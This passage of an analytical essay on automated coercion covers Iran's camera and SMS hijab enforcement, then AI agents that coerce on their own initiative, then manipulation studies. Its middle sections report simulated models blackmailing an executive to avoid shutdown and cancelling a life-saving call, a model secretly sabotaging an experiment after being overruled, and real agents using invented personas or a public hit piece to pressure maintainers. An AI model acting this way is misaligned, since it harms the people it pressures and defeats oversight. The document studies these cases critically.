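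After that, dragging women into vans was politically dangerous, and in April 2023 the police turned to traffic cameras. When a camera recorded an uncovered woman in a car, the registered owner received a warning by text message. That June, a police spokesman said police would confiscate the vehicle after a second offence and refer the woman to the courts after a third, according to The National (2023). Amnesty International's *Iran* (2023) reproduces the figures police published for the first two months.

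| Step taken between 15 April and 14 June 2023 | Number | For every 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Warning by text message | About 991,000 | 1,000 |
| Order by text message to stop using the car for a period | 133,174 | 134 |
| Referral to the courts as a repeat offender | More than 4,000 | 4 |
| Confiscation of the car | 2,000 | 2 |

Only two warnings in a thousand led to a confiscated car. The police could argue that most women covered their hair after the first text, but the police may also have failed to carry out most of their threats, or cameras may have failed to catch women a second time. These figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Software can issue threats with little effort, but someone still has to collect the car.

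Car confiscations later became more common. By March 2024 the authorities had taken the cars of tens of thousands of women, according to Amnesty International (2024), which also collected testimony from 46 people.

The police have since enlisted members of the public through an app called Nazer. UN investigators obtained a copy, which the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes. Vetted users who see an uncovered woman in a car enter its number plate and the place, date and time. The app flags the car to the police and immediately sends the owner a text threatening to impound it if the warning is ignored. In September 2024 an update extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport. The investigators also found that the state had used drones to look for uncovered women, and they heard reports of face recognition software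 at the gate of a Tehran university.

### Mistakes and clean records

A number plate identifies a car and its owner but not the person inside. *With hijab warnings via text, Iran expands digital surveillance on women* (Alliance of Iranian Women, 2025) reports that many men have received warnings for days when, they say, no woman was in the car, and that some women say they were not using their cars at the time. The site campaigns against the government and gives no count of errors, but a system that accepts reports from the public will produce some. Under the compliance formula, such errors weaken the threat.

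Iranian authorities seem to understand the need for assurance. NIAC's *SMS Hijab Policing Escalates in Iran* quotes a friendlier message sent to some car owners, which tells them that they have gone six months without a repeat offence and that their record is now clear. The message gives drivers a reason to keep obeying, since a single lapse would go on their record.

The warnings also put pressure on women through other people. A husband or father who owns the car can lose it because of what his wife or daughter wears, so he may order her to cover her hair. In 2025 the authorities also texted the fathers, brothers and husbands of women who had been reported, even when no car was involved. An abusive man thus learns where a woman has been and gets an official excuse to punish her. The practice offended some of the government's natural supporters, including Grand Ayatollah Naser Makarem Shirazi,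 a senior cleric, who called it contrary to Islamic principles.

People who receive a warning by text have no clear way to appeal. Lawyers in Iran dispute whether the Headquarters for Promoting Virtue and Preventing Vice, which sends many of the texts, has any right to collect personal data. It has not explained how it obtained people's phone numbers, so someone warned by mistake may not know which agency made the mistake.

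### What happened when the police held back

The state backed its text messages about veiling with prosecutions, arrests and flogging. Amnesty International's *Iran* cites a police chief's statement that there were 1,986 criminal cases over veiling in the province of Qom between March 2023 and the following January. In April 2024 the police sent officers across the country to confront women again under the Noor plan, and they arrested at least 618 women that year, according to a human rights organisation that the UN investigators considered credible. In November 2024 the authorities gave Roshnak Alishah 14 lashes over a video in which she appeared without a headscarf and confronted a man who had assaulted her. Courts fined most of the women they sentenced, but a woman who receives a text knows that she could face a harsher punishment.

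It still did not restore obedience. By September 2026 many women in Tehran had stopped wearing a headscarf, and some went out in shorts or with bare shoulders. One student who covers most of her arms and legs told the Associated Press, "I feel like I am wearing too much." Hard-liners wanted a clampdown, but Iran was at war with the United States and its economy was close to collapse. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the father-in-law of the supreme leader, said that wartime conditions prevented the authorities from acting as they should. Pouran Nazemi, an activist in Tehran, said, "They are afraid of protests." Both statements appear in the Associated Press report that The Korea Times published as *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026).

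This is some of the best evidence of how much automated enforcement can do without force. The cameras, the app and the million texts stayed in place or grew, but compliance in the capital fell as the government became less willing to use violence in the street. Warnings lose credibility when the people who receive them can see that nothing happens to others. However, many other things changed after 2022, including how women felt about the rule, and nobody knows how many more would have uncovered their hair without the cameras. Videos from Tehran are also weak evidence about smaller towns.

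In those towns, the state has found it easier to target businesses than individual women. Authorities closed at least 50 cafés, restaurants, wedding halls and clothes shops between late June and early October 2025 for serving women without headscarves, according to Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Iran's New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (2025). Eleven were in Borujerd and ten in Kashan, compared with five in the much larger Tehran. A café owner in Andimeshk said officials had threatened him with serious consequences if anyone saw an unveiled woman there again. He has a lease and a livelihood at a fixed address, and he can turn away every customer who breaks the rule, so one threat to him can replace hundreds of texts to women. Closing his café would require an official with a legal order, but no software.

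Closures continued in 2026, when at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran shut on 19 July for not enforcing the rule, according to figures from the human rights group HRANA cited in Karimi and Lister's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*. More recently, some women have written on social media that clinics and banks refused to serve them without a headscarf, and supporters of the rule have called for boycotts of businesses run by women who don't wear one, according to Fakti's *How the Tehran regime plans to force women to cover their heads*. The women's posts are hard to check. If such refusals became routine, they would put more pressure on women than the text messages do, because it is easier to live without a car than without a doctor. A bill that would have given businesses and citizens more power to enforce the rule has been on hold since December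 2024.

### Cutting off a phone number

In late June 2025, after the war with Israel, Iran's government deactivated the SIM cards of individual journalists and human rights defenders, apparently because they had criticised it online. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), they lost access to calls, banking, education and other essential services, often without notice, and without a court order or formal charge. People told the investigators that to get their numbers back, they had to delete posts, publish pro-government content, close their profiles, or do several of these.

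This works much like the solar company's lock, and the state can check whether someone has obeyed by looking at their public profile. Unlike the Ugandan borrower, who had agreed to repay her loan, the journalist had never agreed to praise the government. The journalist also has less assurance that the phone number will stay on after complying, because the state can switch it off again after the next critical post.

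The authorities could cut off these people's phones without sending an officer, and losing service may have been enough to make some of them give in. But they had other reasons to do so. In August 2025 a police spokesman said officers had arrested 21,000 "suspects", and revolutionary courts were convicting people for what they wrote on social media. The investigators documented cases but gave no total, and Iran has never let them into the country. We therefore don't know how many people deleted their posts to get a phone number back, or how many refused and went without one.

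## Could an AI system coerce people on its own initiative?

An AI agent coerces someone on its own initiative if it chooses whom to threaten and what to demand without an instruction from anyone. People made those choices when Iranian officials cut off journalists' phones and when criminals used AI agents for extortion. In simulations, researchers have often seen models make them on their own. In 2026, at least two agents also pressured real people who stood in the way of a task, and neither person gave in.

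### Blackmail in a fictional office

In June 2025 Anthropic published simulations of 16 models from several developers, including its own Claude. According to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*, Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

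All 16 models blackmailed Kyle at least some of the time. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80% each, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 79%. Kyle was fictional, so these figures don't show how often such a threat would work.

When the researchers removed the conflict over goals, so that the model had only its own shutdown to avoid, it could still turn to blackmail. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency call that would have saved the executive's life. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the study's check on this result, which excluded any model that cancelled the call in more than 1% of control runs, where it had no reason to want the executive dead. All but three of the remaining models cancelled the call in at least half of the main runs, so confusion about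 what cancelling meant probably does not explain the result.

The usual objection is that the scenario left the models few other options. The researchers had made blackmail the only way to avoid replacement, and putting the shutdown and the affair in the same inbox suggested it to the models. The researchers conceded that they had seen no similar behavior in real use. They were concerned about what would happen if companies gave models tools, sensitive information and little oversight, and they cautioned against doing so.

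The objection is a good reason not to read the 96% figure as a forecast for ordinary offices, but it does less to excuse the models, because they could always accept being replaced. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran the blackmail scenario on four openly available models and sorted the responses into six kinds. The mildest were a professional appeal and acceptance.

They also tested whether the models blackmailed in order to survive, as their written reasoning often suggested. GPT-4.5, for example, had cited "the imminent threat of termination of my existence", according to *Study*, a German news report by heise online. For each model, Macar and colleagues took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail, cut each one off at every sentence in turn, and had the model rewrite the rest 100 times. Statements about survival disappeared after one to four rewrites,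 and the decision hardly changed without them. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect on the decision. The researchers concluded that talk of survival was mostly a justification after the fact, and that the decision came from noticing leverage and working out how to use it. A motive can influence a model without appearing in its written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't rule out self-preservation.

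### Why the rates fell

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic now thinks the tendency to blackmail came mainly from earlier training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, rather than from safety training that accidentally rewarded it. The safety training failed to remove the tendency. Almost all of that safety training consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model had no tools and could take no actions.

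Anthropic then tried several remedies on older or smaller models. It first trained one on examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test. The average rate of misconduct over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and asked the AI for advice worked equally well with 1/28 as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

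Anthropic takes this as evidence that teaching reasons works better than teaching examples alone. Its results also show that a good test score doesn't guarantee good behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations unlike the test.

A similar approach did not produce the same improvement in another model. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included honesty and avoiding harm. They trained three versions of the model, giving different reasons for the rules or none. In Anthropic's scenarios, two versions then took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third about as often. The experiment differed from Anthropic's training, since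 the model is far smaller than Claude and one of its new rules was to prefer certain cheeses, but it suggests that other developers can't count on the same improvement.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication outside Anthropic. It ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario a total of 48 times across four models, and none of them carried out the harmful act. But each model faced the blackmail scenario only six times. A model that blackmails in one run out of five would have about a one-in-four chance of never doing so in six runs. The paper calls for harder, less public scenarios, since a model may have encountered the blackmail scenario in its training data.

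### Does the model know it is a test?

Anthropic counts its perfect scores starting with Haiku 4.5, but it did not trust that model's results at release. It chose not to report them in full in the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that the model had often written that it thought the scenarios were tests. The model probably suspected this in many other runs without writing it, so its behaviour might not carry over to a real emergency.

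In 2025 Anthropic compared runs according to whether the model suspected a test, but that method misses suspicions the model does not write down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that avoided this problem by suppressing the internal activity that represents awareness of a test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate then rose from 0% to about 7%. If that holds for real use, some of the improvement came from the model recognising the exercise, but most of the drop from the 2025 rates would remain. However, interfering with a model's internals may also change its behaviour in ways unrelated to tests.

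Lynch and colleagues also tested more than a dozen newer models in new simulations designed to look for misbehavior. When these models acted against the people in charge, they mostly made no threats. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent objected to an experiment and the project lead overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although many stopped or altered the work and told the team.

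An agent with enough access can change the experiment itself without coercing anyone, so coercion is useful to it only when a person controls something it cannot reach. The closest case to blackmail in the new simulations came from a user's request. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help him blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. Lynch and colleagues warn that they adjusted the scenarios to provoke particular models, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking the models.

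### Invented people press a real maintainer

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer, often a volunteer, decides which changes to accept. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to influence that decision during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents using seven models were given a cybersecurity challenge to solve. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project. It researched the maintainers and used several invented people to press one of them to approve the code. When the proposal was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look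 harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI calls this social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or approval. It doesn't report that the agent threatened the maintainer. The maintainer could have refused and lost only the goodwill of people who did not exist. The case is evidence that an agent can deceive and pressure a real person without being told to, but it falls short of coercion.

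AISI says nobody told the agent to deceive and that it did so in pursuit of its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also went beyond the rules in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The tests used permissive settings that are not available to the public.

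Experts in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagree about how to describe this. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the test, in which the agents were given the job of hacking and did it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken unauthorised routes, even though those developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Mitchell's account explains why the agent looked for a way in, but it explains less well why the agent went through a person, which nobody had asked for and the task did not always require.

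### The agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal because it came from an AI agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own with broad permissions. It replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's "prejudice" (Willison, 2026). The roughly 1,100-word post accused him by name of "gatekeeping".

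Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. He believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. He published a rebuttal the same day and did not give in. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

Lynch and colleagues say that the agent meant to coerce Shambaugh. It used his reputation against him because he had refused to approve its code. But it published the post without warning him first, so fear of the post cannot have influenced his decision. It could have turned the post into a threat afterwards by offering to delete it in return for his approval, much as a lender might disable a car and then demand payment to restart it. Shambaugh doesn't describe such an offer. He describes something closer to punishment, which might make the next maintainer more cautious about rejecting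 an agent's code.

The agent may not have acted alone. Its activity record shows that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in. Software was therefore probably running the account, but a person could still have sent it an instruction. The operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claims to have responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent's published instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole.

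Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are careful guesses. The anonymous operator's account is hard to check, and the operator has an obvious reason to blame the agent. 404 Media called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and noted that people had posed as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

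### What an agent would need

| Requirement | Simulation | Real events | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lever | Models found an affair in a mailbox and threatened to expose it | An agent attacked a volunteer's reputation | Agents will use real secrets against people on their own initiative |
| A channel | Email | A blog and a site for sharing code | None, since many agents already have one |
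| Persistence | An agent kept trying after the company had blocked its emails | An agent rewrote its posts when challenged | An agent could sustain a threat for months |
| Human help | An agent coached a simulated colleague into posting for it | Agents advertise paid errands | Hired people would help with a threat |
| A target who gives in | Not measured | Neither maintainer gave in | People would obey a machine's threat |

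An agent that handles someone's email already has a channel and may come across a lever, but blackmail to prevent its own shutdown is weak on both credibility and assurance if the target can have it shut down quickly. An executive in Kyle's position can ask IT to switch the agent off. If he expects that to happen before it can send anything, p in the compliance formula is close to zero. If he gives in, the agent keeps reading his mail and still knows about the affair, so q is high. No experiment has tested this with a person who believed the threat was real. The obedience studies involved no threats.

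Shambaugh could not switch off MJ Rathbun. He could only ask its unknown operator to stop it, and the operator kept it running for six days after the attack. But he recognised that an AI agent had written the post, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come to his house, and he had already removed his personal information from data brokers. Someone who mistook the post for the work of a stalker might have feared violence, and an agent could benefit from that fear even if it could not hurt anyone. Shambaugh thinks the next thousand targets won't be as well prepared.

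### Agents that hire people

Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that agents can overcome their lack of a body by hiring people through labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. The user has to give the agent a payment card or a login. The people it hires, whom Krook calls taskers, might each carry out one harmless-looking part of a crime without knowing about the rest.

Krook's main evidence that this is practical is RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post errands for people to do. One listing asked someone to meet David at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Others asked for a photograph, a restaurant review, and a survey of the quality of a high school in Haiti. Krook acknowledges that the site is opaque and that some users call it a scam.

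The listings show that agents can advertise for human labour, but none involves a crime, so Krook's claim that relatively simple agents are already capable of physical crimes is extrapolated from agents seeking people to run errands. A criminal plan would need secrecy and steps that fit together, and it could easily fail, as the ransomware agent's did when it never saved its own decryption key.

Such a plan could also fail because of the people hired to carry it out. Someone hired to deliver a threatening letter may read it and go to the police. An agent could avoid this by telling each tasker very little, but a tasker who only takes a photograph adds little pressure until someone uses the picture against the target. If a tasker threatens to hurt the target, the case is no longer coercion without force.

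An agent may not need to pay for help. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and concluded that the company was hiding a safety problem. The company's systems blocked its emails to outsiders, so it gave a junior researcher the evidence, kept her informed, and helped her word a public question that would not look like whistleblowing. It warned her that she could lose her job but did not threaten her. Another AI model played the researcher, so the simulation isn't evidence of how a real employee would react.

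### Who would be responsible?

If a person tells an agent to blackmail someone, the person is responsible, as they would be for using any other software. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent is given a lawful goal and invents the threat itself. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. The agent can't be guilty because it has no legal personality and, in law, no mind that can form an intention. The user and the developer can say they did not foresee what it would do.

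English law treats someone who encourages or assists a crime as if they had committed it, but only if they intended to encourage or assist. That requirement is difficult to apply to an AI system. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied "That's very wise", and police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human who wrote those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for Chail's crime, but reached no conclusion about whether the software was culpable. Chail already had his plan, and the chatbot did not threaten him, so the case concerns encouragement rather than coercion.

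Krook proposes to close the gap with strict liability, or responsibility without proof of intent. It would apply to users and taskers when a risk is common knowledge, and to developers for public harm and systemic risks. People who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards would commit an offence based on intent. He considers making the agent itself responsible but rejects the idea as impractical.

Each published incident strengthens the case for holding users responsible, because someone who now gives an agent a mailbox, a broad goal and no supervision can hardly claim that nobody warned them. Extending strict liability to taskers is harder to defend. Krook himself says that a tasker's liability probably depends on what the tasker knew, and a person who takes a photograph for $20 may have no way to find out what it is for. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre,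 told Scientific American that he was wary of rushing to legislate after every incident. He thinks clearer civil liability may deal with failures in testing, but he sees no alternative to a system that holds people accountable for the agents they create and direct.

None of these rules helps a target who cannot find the operator. An employee blackmailed by their own company's agent would at least know whom to sue. AISI disclosed its agents' actions and worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to notify the users involved. Shambaugh found only a few clues to the operator's location and background, and he kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. He has since called for AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, for operators to be liable, and for platforms to have a duty to enforce these rules.

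## How does coercion compare with persuasion, manipulation and built-in limits?

In the UK government's test, the AI agent trying to get its code accepted invented several people to press the maintainer for approval rather than make threats. An operator usually has several ways to get something from another person, and a threat is often not the first one to try.

The lender in the earlier examples coerces the borrower by threatening to stop her car. It could instead persuade her by explaining how much interest she would save by paying today, or manipulate her by sending a reminder on an evening when her phone use suggests that she is tired and worried. It could nudge her by showing a payment screen with the full sum already filled in, or use obstructive design by hiding the form for requesting an extension behind nine other pages. It could also impose a built-in limit by collecting the money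 from her wages before she receives them.

### How each method works

Persuasion gives the target reasons, and she decides whether they are good enough. The borrower can check the interest calculation, agree with it, and still decide that the rent matters more.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself why she acted. A threat, by contrast, works only if the target notices it. Manipulation on this account includes lying, but also playing on a mood or a habit of thought without saying anything false. Susser and colleagues think manipulation does harm even when it leaves people better off, because they end up acting for reasons that are not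 their own.

Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing any option. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit at eye level. Legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a nudge a "hypernudge" when it draws on personal data and keeps rearranging the choices for each user. Uber, for instance, has reminded drivers trying to log off how close they were to an earnings goal. Susser and colleagues judge whether a nudge is manipulative by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. They do not consider a nutrition label manipulative, but they suspect that the cafeteria's fruit display is, though it may still be justified.

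Obstructive design leaves an option open but makes it tedious, as when a company lets people subscribe with one click but makes them go through several screens to cancel. Customers notice the extra steps. The design resembles coercion because it burdens customers who leave, and they may be entitled to leave without that burden. But they usually discover the burden only after they start to cancel, so no threat influenced them beforehand.

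A built-in limit removes an option. For example, a speed limiter stops a van from exceeding 70 miles an hour, so the driver never has to weigh a fine against being late. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the idea that computer code can regulate people much as laws do, and the British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls control by such designs "technological management". Unlike a coercer, the operator doesn't need to make credible threats or assurances, because the limit works whether or not the driver believes in it. It also stops a driver who has a good reason to speed, such as getting a bleeding passenger to hospital.

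Limits can prevent an act much more easily than they can bring one about. A speed limiter, for example, cannot make a driver set off. To make someone act, an operator can use a limit as a threat. When an airline refuses a Chinese debtor's booking, it limits his travel, and the court uses that limit as a threat to make him pay. The solar lock in Uganda works in the same way.

### Is psychological pressure as real as a wall?

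Sætra and Mills (2022) argue in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology* that pressure on the mind can take away freedom just as a physical obstacle can. They are answering critics who say that liberal theory cannot address personalised nudging if it defines freedom as the absence of interference.

One account sorts psychological interference by whether the operator's intentions are open and by what happens to the target's will. A coercive threat openly overrides what the target wants, and a lie does so secretly. Rational persuasion openly changes what she wants, while "subversion of the will" changes it without her realising. The account compares a threat to a moat full of alligators. A wall closes the path completely, but someone could still swim the moat, though the danger makes that option almost worthless. A social network makes a milder threat of this kind when it warns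 a user that it will ban her for posting a certain picture.

Sætra and Mills reserve "coercive" for threats, which is consistent with Nozick's requirement that the coercer communicate a threat. They class hidden influence as manipulation, so they are not claiming that personalised advertising is coercion. They also say that the social disadvantage of staying off a popular network is not a coercive threat, because no identifiable person is making it. They mainly disagree with people who think that only physical obstacles reduce freedom. Their view also differs from that of Anderson, who would ask what power backs the moat.

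Sætra and Mills make another comparison that is less convincing. If a strong man blocks an office door, a weaker colleague is unfree even though she could in theory push past him. They ask why someone who could in theory resist a clever persuader, but in practice cannot, should be any different. By that reasoning, any sufficiently good argument would be interference. They do not go that far, and they accept that nobody could regulate such persuasive power.

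Distinguishing coercion from manipulation is useful because their targets need different help. Someone facing a threat already knows about it and needs a way to refuse safely, while someone being manipulated needs to learn that it is happening, at least if Susser and colleagues are right that an influence becomes one more thing to weigh once the target knows about it.

### A chatbot that sells books

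*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested hidden influence and the effect of disclosing it. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored one |
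|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to steer people towards sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same, without labels and with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% |

When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias, even though they chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance. Adding caveats to the other books was the tactic most strongly associated with success, followed by describing them flatly. The chatbot praised the sponsored books in nearly every case, so the researchers could not tell how much the praise helped.

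The labels should have made the influence visible, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. This is a problem for the view that manipulation depends on concealment. People may have read the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice, or some influences may work even on people who know about them.

Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But more than 60% of every group took the dollar, so most participants cared little which book they got. The experiment did not test more important choices, such as a mortgage, where people might be harder to steer.

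Crude emotional tactics may add less to persuasion than one would expect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the studies on public policy, one version of the model had a hidden goal, and another had the same goal plus instructions to use manipulative tactics. The instructed version used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other. Both changed people's views more than static information cards did, but the instructed version did not do significantly better. Explicit instructions did help on some measures in the studies of investments and food supplements, so the result depends on the subject.

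The book experiment offers less support for worries about nudging. Showing sponsored books first in the chat gained only 4.4 percentage points over the search page, which could be due to chance. But the placement was the same for everyone, so the experiment does not test Yeung's hypernudge, which is personalised. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier studies of personalised messages conflict, with one finding a clear advantage and another only a small effect.

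### Out-arguing the experts

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

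The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers trailed the AI by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

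The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. If persuasion means giving people reasons they can evaluate, an AI that persuades by sending more claims than anyone can check comes close to manipulation. Knowingly including false claims would be manipulation.

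The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a median of 10 months later. The humans' effect was no longer detectable by then. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A lock gives the borrower a new reason to pay every time a payment falls due, so its effect does not fade in this way. The solar lock in Uganda raised repayment by 19 percentage points on loans of about $81, whereas the charity test involved at most £1.

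### What the Amazon settlement can prove

The best-known evidence on obstructive design comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

A company would be unlikely to keep a tedious cancellation process that lost it money, so the case suggests that obstruction is profitable until a regulator intervenes. But the settlement does not measure how many people gave up halfway, and it covered enrolment as well as cancellation, so the total cannot be attributed to obstruction alone. Measuring the effect of obstruction would require an experiment that gives some subscribers a one-click exit and others a long one, then compares how many leave.

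The immediate effect of built-in limits is easier to establish. When an airline refuses to sell a ticket to a listed Chinese debtor, it prevents that purchase, though the debtor may travel another way.

### Is the harm done to each person or to everyone?

Some political philosophers object to automated influence mainly because of its effects on society, rather than on each individual. They argue that targeted advertisements rarely change anyone's mind, and that little is usually at stake when they do. But an effect too small to matter to one person can change the overall result when a company applies it to millions. This gives a few companies power that nobody granted them and that outsiders can't check. The philosophers argue that automated influence also damages public debate, because people who believe that someone is steering their neighbours stop taking their neighbours' arguments seriously.

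The claim about weak individual effects relied on older studies of online advertising. A chatbot that can double the rate at which people choose a product, without most of them noticing, gives each customer a stronger complaint than those studies suggest. The argument about collective effects is more convincing. A 1.9-point shift after 10 months would be hard to notice in one voter, but it could matter to a campaign that held such conversations with an entire electorate, and to everyone who lost as a result.

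The argument is less useful for coercion, because the Gandhinagar doctor who lost nearly everything in a digital arrest would have the same complaint if she had been the only victim. It applies better when one operator can put the same pressure on a whole population, such as a lender whose devices are in every car in town. The philosophers also admit that the obvious remedy, an authority strong enough to control the companies, would gain much of the power the companies now have.

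### When would an operator choose a threat?

Persuasion requires a willing listener. Participants in the debating experiments had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour, but a debtor who ignores the lender's calls will not spend 14 minutes discussing her obligations. Manipulation requires some contact too, and it works best on people who have no firm preference, unlike a debtor who has already decided not to pay. A threat can change what she does without changing her mind, and the person making it can demand a particular act by a particular day.

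But the target of a threat knows that somebody is acting against her, and she may complain, organise with others or leave. Iran's texts about headscarves, for example, offended even some of the government's natural supporters. Exposure seems to hurt a manipulator less. When Salvi and colleagues told participants which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by only about five percentage points.

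Coercion therefore suits operators who have little to fear from the target's anger. An anonymous extortionist will never deal with the victim again, and a state can punish those who protest. A lender with a signed contract can say that the borrower agreed to the lock. A shop that wants its customers back next month has good reason to prefer a chatbot. Delivery platforms are somewhere in between, because they need their couriers to return tomorrow, but a vague fear of suspension leaves couriers with no message to show a judge.

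Operators can also combine methods, as the digital arrest callers did with their threat of arrest and their false promise of a refund.

### What a court can see

A threat usually leaves a record, because the target has to receive it. In the USASF case, the judge could assign a dollar amount to each wrongful lockout and each day of mistaken warning tones. The hard part of investigating anonymous extortion is finding the sender. A regulator investigating obstructive design can sign up, try to cancel, and count the screens.

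Manipulation is much harder to prove. The target is a poor witness because she didn't notice it, and every conversation is different. If a chatbot is slightly unenthusiastic about one book and enthusiastic about another, nothing it writes looks unlawful on its own. The best evidence would be the operator's instructions to the model, which only the operator has. The law may also require proof of harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Steering a customer to the wrong novel would not meet that standard.

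The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence and on the cases in earlier sections.

| Method | Does the target notice? | Can she refuse? | Cost to the operator | Evidence that it works | Proof in court |
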